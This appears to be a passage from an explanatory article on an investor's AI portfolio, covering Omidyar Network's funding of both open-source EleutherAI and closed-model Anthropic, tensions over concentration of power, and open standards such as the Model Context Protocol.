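Shivkumar's portfolio includes both EleutherAI, which publishes its models in unusual detail, and Anthropic, which keeps its main models closed. In 2023, Omidyar Network described open-source models as a way to promote competition and limit the power of a few companies. Its account of its investment approach also calls for more "mission- and safety-driven" companies to succeed, and it invested in Anthropic because of its commitment to safety. But the more Anthropic succeeds, the more it may add to the concentration of power that the open-source grants are meant to reduce. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026.

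Shivkumar's own published explanation is more general. He told ImpactAlpha that month that there was "a narrow window to shape how AI infrastructure gets built". He thinks impact investors put too much into applications, the products people use directly, and should invest at every level, "from energy to compute to the token". (Compute is processing power, and tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes.) This explains why he would fund a chip company, a dataset and a model developer at once, but he did not say when a model should be open.

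Part of the answer may be that a company can be closed in one area and open in another, as the Columbia paper's approach would suggest. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software and data, is open, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. OpenUK sees the same pattern among American AI companies generally, which keep their models closed but accept that the tools and standards around them must be open.
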